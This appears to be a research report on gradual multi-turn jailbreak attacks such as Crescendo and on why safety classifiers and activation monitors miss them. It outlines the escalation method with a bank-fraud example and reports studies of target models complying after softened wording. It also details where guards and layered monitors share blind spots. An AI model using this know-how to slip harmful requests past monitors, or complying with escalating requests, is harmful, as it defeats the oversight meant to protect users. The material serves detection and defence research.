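# Gradual escalation attacks on safety classifiers: how intent spread over many turns is detected, and how S-shaped detection curves mislead

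## What is a gradual escalation attack, and what does a safety classifier see of it?

A gradual escalation attack is a way of getting a chatbot to produce material it would normally refuse to. The user starts with harmless questions on a related subject, moves towards the forbidden material in small steps, and ends with a request that the chatbot would have refused had it come first. Security researchers class the technique as a jailbreak, their general term for inputs that make a language model break its safety rules.

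Companies that run chatbots often use a second program, called a safety classifier or guard model, to label messages or whole conversations safe or unsafe. The chat model it protects is called the target model. A guard that checks one message at a time has difficulty detecting gradual escalation, because most of the messages are ones an ordinary person might send.

### The three phases

For example, in the harmless phase of a conversation about bank security, the user asks how banks confirm that a caller owns an account. Students and worried customers ask the same question.

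The conversation next enters a gray zone, where a request could serve an innocent or a harmful purpose. The user asks which of those checks fail most often, and why. Both a person who trains bank staff and a fraudster would need the answer, and the message doesn't show which of them is writing, so a guard may be right to be unsure at this point. Some guards have a label for such cases. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models that add "controversial" to the usual "safe" and "unsafe", for content whose proper label depends on context or on whose safety policy applies.

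In the explicit phase, the user asks for a script to get past the checks on another person's account. This last and plainest request is the endpoint. Many target models would refuse it if it came in the first turn (a turn is one user message and the reply to it). After several turns of friendly discussion, the same request looks like a small addition to what the model has already written.

Microsoft, whose researchers studied the attack early, explained in a 2024 post on its security blog why both the target model and the input filter can miss it. Each prompt looks ordinary to the target model because it builds on text the model produced one step before. The input filter misses the attack because no single prompt is a threat and keywords do not reveal the purpose, so the pattern shows only when the messages are taken together.

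### Crescendo and the MHJ conversations

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (April 2024) introduced the best-known version of the attack, Crescendo. The attacker starts with a general question about the subject, then keeps referring back to the model's replies and asking for slightly more each time. The paper also presented Crescendomation, a program that runs the whole conversation without a human. On part of AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, Crescendomation outperformed other jailbreak techniques by 29 to 61% on GPT-4 and by 49 to 71% on Gemini Pro. Those models are now outdated, but testers still use "Crescendo" as a label for the whole family of attacks. Microsoft reported that the attack usually needs fewer than ten turns. It warned other vendors and changed its own filters to check the earlier conversation as well as the latest message.

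In August 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a common test set of human-written attacks. Experienced red teamers (people developers pay to attack their systems) had up to 30 minutes per attempt to get a given harmful answer from a defended model, using as many turns as they liked. The main experiment used 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Human reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier checked the claimed successes, and 91.62% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. MHJ holds 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, an average of just over five each.

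Researchers now test guard models on MHJ, although it was not quite made for that. Every conversation in it succeeded against a target model, but the team deliberately left guard models out of the experiment, so the attackers never had to get past one. These conversations may therefore be easier for a guard to catch than attacks by people who know it is there. MHJ also contains no innocent conversations, so testers have to find those elsewhere to measure false alarms. Only some of the attacks are gradual. The red teamers labelled each conversation with its dominant tactic, and the labels include disguised text and plain direct requests as well as slow coaxing, so the share of MHJ that a guard catches covers a mixture of tactics.

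Gradual attacks may succeed partly because a longer conversation gives the attacker more tries. In *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) ran controlled comparisons and found evidence that success depends more on how the attacker arranges the harmful aim across turns than on matched increases in context length or number of queries. The survey sorts attacks by where that arrangement happens. Some attackers escalate the dialogue, which is the subject of this report. Others keep the harmful goal fixed and revise their strategy after each reply, run several branches of a conversation and carry lessons between them, or split the goal over separate sessions and put the pieces together afterwards. A single attack can combine several of these methods.

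### What a guard model reads

Guard models are usually language models, and often small ones. Qwen3Guard has two versions. One writes its verdict as text, and the other has an added component that classifies the target model's reply token by token (a word or piece of a word) as it is generated.

A safety classifier's ability to detect an attack depends first on what text its operator gives it. Giving it only the current user message takes the least compute, but the operator can also include the last few turns or the full conversation. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish turn-level, session-level and cross-session observation. They include the cross-session category because an attacker can spread the pieces of an attack over unconnected chats, so that no single conversation reveals the aim.

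A guard can receive a whole conversation and still be instructed to judge only the latest message. The test instructions printed in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) present a conversation, list the forbidden categories, and request a verdict on only the last user message or only the last reply. The earlier turns serve as background. *TRACE* (2026) rewrote the instructions for Llama Guard 3, a widely used open guard from Meta. The adapted guard receives the full conversation and is told to consider how the user's requests are changing and what they are building towards. A message that looks benign alone counts as unsafe if the conversation is steering towards harm. The guard runs after every reply from the target model, and a stock refusal replaces any reply that it flags. Because the same classifier can receive the same conversation under either set of instructions, a description of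 a test is incomplete unless it states what the guard was told to judge.

The guard may also read the target model's reply, which can matter more than the user's message in a gradual attack. A question like "Which checks fail most often?" can get a harmless answer or a dangerous one, and a guard that reads only prompts cannot tell which one the model gave.

A classifier that reads replies can fail in additional ways. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that scores a reply as it streams to the user and can stop it midway. Besides ordinary misses and false alarms, such a guard can stop a reply that looked bad at first but would have remained safe, or stop a reply only after the user has read the unsafe part. The report also notes that almost all the harmful replies in typical test collections are openly harmful from the start, so a guard can score well by reading only the prompt. To test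 for this, *HaloGuard 2.0* uses matched pairs, in which the same prompt has one safe and one unsafe reply.

### From a score to an alarm

A guard commonly gives content a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, that is higher when the content looks more harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and a score above it raises an alarm. The threshold has no natural value, and a guard may need more than one. For example, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) used 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for replies in all its experiments. When a guard scores a conversation turn by turn, the alarm turn is the first turn whose score exceeds the threshold.

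Recall is the share of attacks that the guard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. A careful report specifies whether those cases are messages or conversations.

Suppose a guard scores four attacks at 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30, and five innocent conversations at 0.60, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The threshold then decides what the guard appears to be worth:

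| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Recall | Innocent conversations flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The guard is the same in all three rows. To compare guards without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent conversation. The four attacks and five innocent conversations here form 20 pairs. The attacks at 0.95 and 0.80 each score higher than all five innocent conversations, the one at 0.55 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.30 scores higher than three. The attack therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

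A guard with a respectable AUROC can still be unusable, because real attacks are rare. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that harassment made up 0.88% of the production traffic it studied. At that rate, 88 of 10,000 conversations would contain harassment. A guard with 75% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 66 of them but also flag 99 of the 9,912 innocent conversations, so most of its alarms would be wrong. At the 20% false positive rate in the middle row of the table, it would flag nearly 2,000 innocent conversations.

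The false positive rate depends heavily on which innocent cases the tester picks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested its classifiers on two sets of legitimate chemistry questions. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which are much harder and more specialised. Larger classifiers generally did better on both sets, which suggests that part of the problem is a lack of chemical understanding. For gradual escalation attacks, the innocent conversations that look most similar come from professionals asking detailed questions about a sensitive subject, and a test that uses small talk as its innocent cases will miss them.

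### Refusals, flags and verdicts

Papers on jailbreaks report three kinds of event that are easy to mix up. The target model may refuse. The guard may flag a message, a reply or the conversation. And after the experiment is over, a judge (a person, a program or another language model) decides whether the attacker got what he wanted. The judge is part of the experiment and protects nobody. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues keep it formally apart from the monitor that a deployed system runs. In their notation an attack succeeds if the judge's score $s_t$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ at some turn $t$ within the allowed number of turns $N$:

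$$\exists\, t \le N \quad \text{such that} \quad s_t \ge \tau.$$

This $\tau$ belongs to the judge. The guard has a threshold of its own, and nothing ties the two together.

In the bank conversation, the guard might raise an alarm in the gray zone, and the target model might then refuse the endpoint. The judge would record a failed attack, but the alarm would still count toward the guard's recall. The target model might also comply without the guard raising any alarm. The attack success rate can therefore be low with a poor guard, if the target model refuses reliably, or high with an excellent guard, if the experimenters never switched it on.

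Some studies, such as *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), record a block by the provider's classifier separately from a refusal that a judge has labelled. That study tests whether an oversized opening request changes the answer to a later one. The safety filter on one of its judge models sometimes returned an empty answer, and the study recorded the label as missing when shorter excerpts did not help.

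The roles are even harder to tell apart because one program can fill two of them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses WildGuard, a guard model, only to decide whether replies are refusals. WildGuard agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.5% of the replies to 450 test prompts. That figure measures how well it identifies refusals, not how many attacks it would stop.

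Judges also disagree, particularly about multi-turn attacks. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a reply may refuse the final request and still contain useful pieces of the answer. Requiring three different judges to agree on each success substantially lowered the reported success rates of two attack methods, FITD and CoA, whose own judges had been lenient. Crescendo's rates held up better. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make payments, avoids this problem by checking which payments the agent executed. It also ran two model judges as an audit, and one of them missed 35.6% of the confirmed outcomes.

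### Cisco's paired test of 15 models

The largest recent comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks on commercial models comes from the network company Cisco. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090. The multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, and the attacker could adapt after each reply. Cisco counts attacks rather than conversations, and each conversation contains about 4.8 attacks on average.

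Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table lists the eight models whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-turn rate.

| Target model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
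| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The models rank quite differently in the single-turn and multi-turn tests. GPT-5.4 was almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but over many turns attacks on it succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on Claude. Amazon's three Nova models all did better over many turns than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite went from the fourth most exposed of the 15 models in the single-turn test to the least exposed in the multi-turn test. Switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode halved its multi-turn attack success rate. Small differences between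 models are less reliable. If Cisco spread the attacks evenly, each model faced about 466, which gives a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way for a model near 12%, and seven of the 15 models lie between 11% and 17%.

The Nova results suggest that more turns don't always help the attacker, but they may partly reflect the test design. Cisco ran each model through both tests, but the single prompts and the multi-turn attacks were separate collections that used different tricks. A model with a weakness for one kind of single-prompt trick would do badly on the single-prompt test for that reason alone. *APort Vault* made a cleaner comparison by replaying each of its attacks in both forms. At three of its difficulty levels, nearly all of the multi-turn advantage came from one family of attacks in one source group. However, its setting, payments by AI agents, is very different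 from Cisco's.

The headline figures are also not specific to gradual escalation. Conley and Chang report five families of multi-turn strategy, including role-play, reframing after a refusal and splitting a request into pieces. Crescendo-style escalation had the lowest success rate of the five, 20.04% over all models, against 29.89% for role-play. Within every family, the gap between the most and least exposed models was at least 79 percentage points, so the target model mattered far more than the attacker's strategy. The success labels come from Cisco's own pipeline, and the report takes them as given.

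All of these percentages measure target models. Conley and Chang tested base models without the content filters that a finished product may have, and they didn't report any guard's recall or false positive rate. In its announcement of the study, Cisco concludes that protection has to move outside the model, and it mentions its own security product in the same passage. Chang was more measured in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, saying that guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it. The percentages do show how many attacks would be left for a guard to catch. Unless something else caught them, nearly nine in ten attacks would get through with Grok 4.1 Fast in its non-reasoning mode, compared with about one in thirteen with Nova 2 Lite.

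## Do guards react to harmful intent or to how plainly it is stated?

Over the course of a gradual escalation attack, the requests become more harmful and the user states the aim more plainly. A guard that flags nothing until the end could be responding to either change. To tell which, a tester has to vary the wording while keeping the request the same.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used 647 harmful requests from three public test collections. Each request has an indirect version that implies the aim, a direct version that states it, and a blunt version that states it without softening. One of the three is the original wording, and a language model wrote the other two. Karne calls each set of three a ladder.

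The experiment only works if all three versions ask for the same thing. Two language models judged every ladder, and two people checked a sample of 100. The two people found that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sampled ladders. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of cases, but reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33%, compared with 17% expected from guessing. Most of their errors swapped the direct and blunt versions. The difference in explicitness between the indirect version and the other two is therefore well supported, but the difference between direct and blunt is less certain.

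### Guards flag least where the target answers most

The target model was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. It replied to each version eight times, and Karne counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. Four guards screened the prompts, including gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons over a written policy. Karne set each threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and used the same threshold for all three wordings.

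| | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the target answered, of 647 | 340 | 71 | 12 |
| Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Flagged by Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| Flagged by WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| Flagged by gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

A flag adds nothing if the target model would have refused anyway, so Karne also measured recall separately on answered and refused requests. Among the indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of those the target refused and 4% of those it answered. The figures were 55% and 26% for Qwen3Guard, 63% and 47% for WildGuard, and 63% and 55% for gpt-oss-safeguard. With Qwen3Guard in front of it, this target would answer about 250 of the 647 indirect requests without the guard flagging them, compared with about 22 of the direct ones and 3 of the blunt ones.

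Karne tested whether indirect requests are milder, and so acceptable to answer, using the 344 requests that the target refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. Two automatic graders compared the answers with the original request, and for 86% of the requests both rated at least one answer harmful. The guards missed between 153 and 321 of the 344 requests.

Changes in wording can also have less serious effects. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), replacing individual words in harmful prompts lowered the refusal rates of five Qwen3.5 models by 8 to 20 percentage points. The share of replies that a separate classifier labeled harmful rose by less than 3 points, so most of the prompts that were no longer refused still did not get harmful help.

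Another objection is that the answered requests at any one level may be less serious than the refused ones, because they are different requests. Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm, and in each category the four guards together still flagged refused requests more often than answered ones. This controls for severity only roughly, since severity also varies within a category. The flag rates in the table are stronger evidence because they come from the same 647 requests in different wordings.

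The paper's title fits some guards much better than others. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the gap between refused and answered indirect requests is small, and it disappeared when Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B as the target. The guard's recall on answered requests was also lower for direct wording (39%) than for indirect wording (55%). Its scores cluster so near the maximum that 17 to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs, so Karne had to use the majority verdict from three runs.

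### Why a high AUROC can hide the misses

WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect requests, yet it caught fewer than half of those the target model answered. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) explains that AUROC is an average over all pairs of one harmful and one harmless case and uses no threshold.

At a 1% false positive rate, a request is flagged only if it scores higher than 99% of the harmless prompts. A request that scores higher than 95% of them contributes to a high AUROC but is not flagged. WildGuard flagged 54% of the indirect requests, so for its AUROC to reach 0.96, the requests it missed must still have scored higher than about 92% of the harmless prompts on average.

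Gao, who studied monitors for AI agents, reports a more extreme case in which one monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow a 5% false alarm rate.

Lowering the threshold lets the guards catch some of the requests they missed. At a 10% false positive rate, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177, and Qwen3Guard missed 85 instead of 245. Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. But one in ten harmless prompts would then trigger an alarm, which is unworkable when attacks are rare.

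The number of misses also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the thresholds. When Karne set them on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a different collection of real conversations, Qwen3Guard's misses rose from 245 to 330 at the same nominal 1% false-positive rate.

### The steering test

The flag rates show that verdicts change with wording. To test whether explicitness itself causes the change, Karne altered Qwen3Guard's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text.

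Karne took half of the requests and measured how the activations differed between the blunt and indirect versions of each. The average difference gives an explicitness direction. If $h_i^\ell$ is the activation for request $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $S$ is the set of requests used, the direction is

$$e^\ell \propto \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\left[h_i^\ell(\text{blunt}) - h_i^\ell(\text{indirect})\right].$$

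Karne then took the indirect requests from the other half that the target had answered and added this direction to their activations, leaving the text unchanged. A push of size 1 equals the average distance between the indirect and blunt versions of a request.

| Direction added | No push | Push of 0.2 | Push of 0.5 | Push of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| Explicitness, harm component removed | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
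| Explicitness, from harmless requests | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

The percentages are the shares of requests that Qwen3Guard flagged. Random pushes of the same size did almost nothing, so the effect does not come from disturbing the model in general. Karne computed the direction in the third row from harmless WildChat prompts in three wordings. Pushing along it still moved nearly all the verdicts to unsafe, so plain wording counts as a sign of harm for this guard.

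The test covers one guard and one way of finding a direction. Removing a single harm component also doesn't remove everything the guard may encode about harm. Karne therefore treats the result as consistent with the explanation rather than as proof of it.

### Monitors that read the target's activations

A guard that reads only text might miss something that the target model represents internally, so Karne tested three monitors that use Gemma's activations. Two were probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. The third, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. All three did no better than text-only guards, flagging 66 to 71% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused but only 21 to 24% of those it answered. Gemma's internal signal of harm weakened as the wording softened, which also weakens any monitor built on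 that signal.

A month later, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, asked whether such monitors catch more than the target model's refusals do. They treated refusal as a detector and counted each refused harmless prompt as a false alarm. Their main test used 1,712 harmful prompts reworded to look harmless and 536 harmless prompts reworded to look harmful. The typical model of the 15 tested refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

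| Detector | Harmful prompts caught, median over 15 models |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the instruction | 23% |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |

The same Latent Guard method does much better when it reads the activations a few tokens later. By then the model has largely settled whether it will refuse, so the monitor may be reading that decision instead of judging the request. Mishra and colleagues checked this with prompts that one model refused and another answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which model A's monitor predicts A's own refusals on the prompts where A and B disagree. They computed

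$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

$\Pi$ would be 0 if both monitors gave every prompt the same score, because a score that predicted A's refusals would mispredict B's to the same degree. Latent Guard's median $\Pi$ was 0.05 at the end of the instruction and 0.42 just before the reply. Of the 38 combinations of monitor, training data and reading position, those with a $\Pi$ of 0.25 or more beat the model's refusals by 4 to 10 points, while those with 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points.

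The study identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, which also accounts for part of the gain. In a sample of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the rest were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently. The 32% for refusal is therefore too low, and the late reading's advantage may be smaller than it looks.

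These results narrow the scope of Karne's explanation. Mishra and colleagues accept that explicitness can account for the misses that the monitor and the target share at the end of the instruction. But they argue that the two share misses just before the reply because the monitor is picking up the target's decision about whether to answer. This second problem is worse for an operator, because an attacker who persuades the target to answer also lowers the monitor's score.

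Separate text classifiers can do better, however. Mishra and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial classifier that receives a written definition of harm. It caught 67% of the harmful prompts at the same false alarm rate, and about half of those that the target answered. But when the requests it had caught in plain wording were framed persuasively, it missed 46% of them. Its developer, TypeSafe, has not published Jev's size or training data.

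### Why a second monitor adds little

Operators often run several monitors in the hope that one catches what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the condition for this to work. If two monitors miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same attacks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

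A second monitor adds less the more its misses overlap with those of the first. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, counting an alarm from either member as an alarm from the pair. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests at a false positive rate of 1.8%, only slightly fewer than the 116 that gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed at the same rate. When Karne held the pair's false positive rate to 1%, it missed 163, more than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard had missed alone.

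Karne blames a shared blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than chance predicts. But for the best pair, the limit on combined false alarms matters more. Each guard has to use a stricter threshold to leave room for the other's false alarms. At a 0.5% false positive rate, WildGuard alone misses 221 requests and gpt-oss-safeguard alone misses 238. Even if their misses had been independent, the pair would have missed 149, only four fewer than the single guard's 153. Averaging the two guards' rankings worked better, with 133 misses, but no other pair beat the best single guard that way.

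Alotaibi and Ahmed are also cautious about blaming particular pairs of safeguards. Among the seven safeguards they tested, no pair's failures were clearly more correlated than the results of two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model.

### Training on matched wordings

Karne next trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. In each case Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of the WildChat prompts. The table shows recall on the indirect test requests that the target answered, false positive rates on two kinds of harmless prompt, and average recall on 24 outside test sets. XSTest consists of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

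| Training data | Recall, answered indirect requests | False positives, indirect harmless prompts | False positives, XSTest | Recall, outside test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful ladders | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless ladders | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Both ladders plus hard negatives | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
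| Both ladders, harm-word ladder, distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

The paper reports improved recall for two versions of the training. Training the guard on harmful requests in all three wordings raises recall from 24% to 98%. But all its indirectly worded training examples are harmful, so it learns to associate indirect wording with harm and flags 16% of harmless prompts worded that way. Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings lowers that rate to 1.1% and recall to 89%, the figure in the abstract.

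The remaining drawback is that false positives on XSTest rise from 0.4% to 9.4%. A common remedy is to add hard negatives, which are safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal. They lowered the XSTest rate by only about one percentage point and eliminated the gain on the outside test sets. Many of these prompts are indirect questions on sensitive subjects labeled "safe", so the guard learned to treat that style as safe. Adding the hard negatives without the ladders did much more damage, and recall on answered indirect requests fell to 4%.

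The last row shows a better compromise. Karne added a ladder of harmless requests that contain alarming words, and a distillation term, which penalises the guard for moving its scores on harmless text away from those of the original guard. Together these halved the false positives on XSTest and slightly lowered recall on the outside sets. The pattern held for Llama Guard 3, but its false positives on XSTest were higher, at 13% even with this method.

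The 89% probably overstates how well the method works, because the same rewriting procedure produced the training and test ladders. The guard was therefore tested on the style of wording it was trained on. The 11-point improvement on the outside sets is a better guide to what an operator could expect. The harmless ladder also came from ordinary chatbot prompts, so its 1.1% false positive rate may not hold for detailed, borderline questions from a nurse or security engineer.

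*Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains safety classifiers with descriptions of intent. Human annotators read each prompt and wrote one sentence on what the user seemed to want. They marked prompts for removal when the intent was too ambiguous to describe reliably, so the dataset may lack some of the borderline messages that matter most in a gradual attack.

### The early turns of an escalating conversation

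Karne's results suggest that a guard that judges each message alone is weakest before the endpoint, when the user already wants harmful material but has not said so plainly. On those turns, the target is most likely to answer and the guard is least likely to flag the message. Once the wording is blunt, the guard flags nearly everything, but the target would refuse most of those requests anyway. Such a guard would also flag more messages as a conversation became more explicit, so it could produce an S-shaped detection curve without any memory of earlier turns.

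Karne kept the request fixed across the ladder, whereas in a real escalation the attacker changes it from turn to turn, and the first questions may be harmless. A guard is right to let harmless questions through, so its low flag rate on early turns reflects both correct passes and missed attacks. Karne's 15% or 40% therefore cannot be read as recall at the start of a conversation.

All of Karne's requests were single messages in English, with no earlier turns that might have revealed the aim. A guard that receives the conversation history has more evidence than the wording of one message.

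## How much of the conversation should a detector read?

An operator can send a detector anything from the current message alone to several linked sessions, with or without the target model's replies. Longer excerpts give the detector more evidence. In the bank conversation, the request for a script looks much worse next to the earlier question about which identity checks fail most often. A short window may miss that connection, because an attacker can put more messages between the two than the window holds.

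Reading more text takes more computation. A transformer, the kind of network behind most guard models, compares every token with every other token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 messages of 256 tokens each. Encoding them as one text of 6,144 tokens takes about 37.7 million comparisons per layer, while encoding them separately would take about 1.6 million.

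Extra text can also make a detector less accurate, and the studies that have measured this appear to contradict each other.

### Evidence for reading one message at a time

Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested GradSafe, a detector that works from inside the target model. GradSafe adds a compliant opening ("Sure") after the user's text and calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. This set of changes is called the gradient, and developers use it to train models. GradSafe never applies the changes. It only compares their direction with the average direction for a set of known unsafe prompts:

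$$S(x) = \cos\left(\nabla_{\theta_S} L(x \oplus t,\, t),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the user's text, $t$ is the compliant opening, and $L$ is the training loss, which measures how unlikely $t$ is after $x$ under the model. $\theta_S$ is the set of parameters on which safe and unsafe prompts differ most, and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the reference direction. A higher score means the two directions are closer. This gradient is unrelated to the escalation gradient, which is the rise in harm score from turn to turn.

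GradSafe is designed for single prompts, so Sheta and Masoudi moved a window along each conversation. At every user message, they joined that message to the ones just before it and scored the result. They gave the conversation the highest of these scores. In the full-history version, they joined all the user's messages and scored them once. They always left out the target model's replies.

They compared the 537 MHJ attacks with 2,000 WildChat conversations of similar length. They also ran an automated Crescendo attack with 200 HarmBench goals against Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded in 149 runs, and the other 51 crashed before finishing. The table shows the AUROC for each combination they tested.

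| User messages read at once | GradSafe on Llama 3.1, MHJ | GradSafe on Qwen2.5, MHJ | GradSafe on Llama 3.1, Crescendo | Llama Guard 3, MHJ | Llama Guard 3, Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.561 | 0.502 | – | 0.139 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.564 | 0.365 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.573 | 0.305 | 0.453 | 0.148 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.555 | 0.301 | – | – |
| All | 0.738 | 0.591 | 0.316 | 0.441 | 0.194 |

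On MHJ with Llama 3.1, GradSafe did best with one message and got worse as the window grew. Seven messages and full history were nearly tied for worst. At a threshold that flags 10% of the innocent conversations, recall was 51% with one message and 32% with full history. GradSafe also did worse with more context in conversations with at least seven user messages, where the AUROC was 0.862 with one message and 0.741 with full history.

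Sheta and Masoudi attribute the decline to dilution, meaning that harmless messages in the window weaken the signal from the harmful one. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the gradient for a joined text is the sum of its messages' gradients, which are all the same size. One message has a cosine of 0.6 with the unsafe reference, and the others point in unrelated directions. Joining $W$ messages then gives a cosine of $0.6/\sqrt{W}$, which is 0.35 for three messages and 0.23 for seven. Innocent conversations have less of this signal to lose, so the attacks' scores move closer to theirs.

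The loss was largest for "hidden intention streamline", the MHJ tactic that most resembles gradual escalation. AUROC on this tactic fell from 0.801 with one message to 0.701 with seven.

Dilution doesn't explain why full history did best on Qwen2.5, but all the scores there are so close to random guessing that their order matters little. On Llama 3.1, the researchers tried to correct for dilution by subtracting the score of the surrounding context, and detection got worse.

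The choice of innocent conversations mattered more than the size of the window. The three-message version reached an AUROC of 0.98 instead of 0.76 when tested against 183 innocent conversations that a language model had written about subjects like cooking and travel. A threshold that flagged 9% of those conversations flagged 91% of the ones from WildChat. The model-written conversations were easy to tell apart from attacks because they were polished and mostly two turns long.

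### When the user's messages look harmless

The Crescendo results are mostly worse than guessing. With three messages, GradSafe scored a successful attack above an innocent conversation in only 31% of pairs, and Llama Guard 3 did so in 15%. At a 10% false positive rate, Llama Guard 3 caught none of the 149 attacks. Reversing the scores wouldn't give a usable detector, because GradSafe would then rank the MHJ attacks below innocent conversations.

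Sheta and Masoudi found that in the successful attacks, the attacker rarely stated the final request directly. The messages were formal questions about history, policy or fiction, and the dangerous material usually appeared only in the target's reply. Karne found the same weakness in guards that judged single indirect requests.

Part of the poor result probably comes from the conversations being compared. The WildChat sample includes some jailbreak templates and role-play tests, which the researchers noticed and kept as innocent cases because real traffic contains them. The Crescendo attacks also average 3.1 user messages, whereas 63% of the innocent conversations have more than three, and a longer conversation has more chances to produce one high score. But these extra chances can't fully explain the result, because the full-history version gives each conversation only one score and still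 reached just 0.316.

The way Crescendo handles refusals may lower the scores further. When the target refuses, the program goes back and tries a different message, so the remaining messages are probably ones that Llama 3.1 did not refuse, and GradSafe takes its signal from that same model.

Llama Guard 3 was at a disadvantage because Meta designed it to judge replies as well as prompts, and here it saw only the prompts. Sheta and Masoudi therefore don't treat its scores as evidence of a general weakness. They left out the replies because they wanted an alarm before the target writes anything. Once a harmful reply exists, the user may already have read it, or an AI agent may have taken an irreversible action. However, this only justifies leaving out the reply that the target is about to write. A detector can read the earlier replies and still raise an alarm before the next one.

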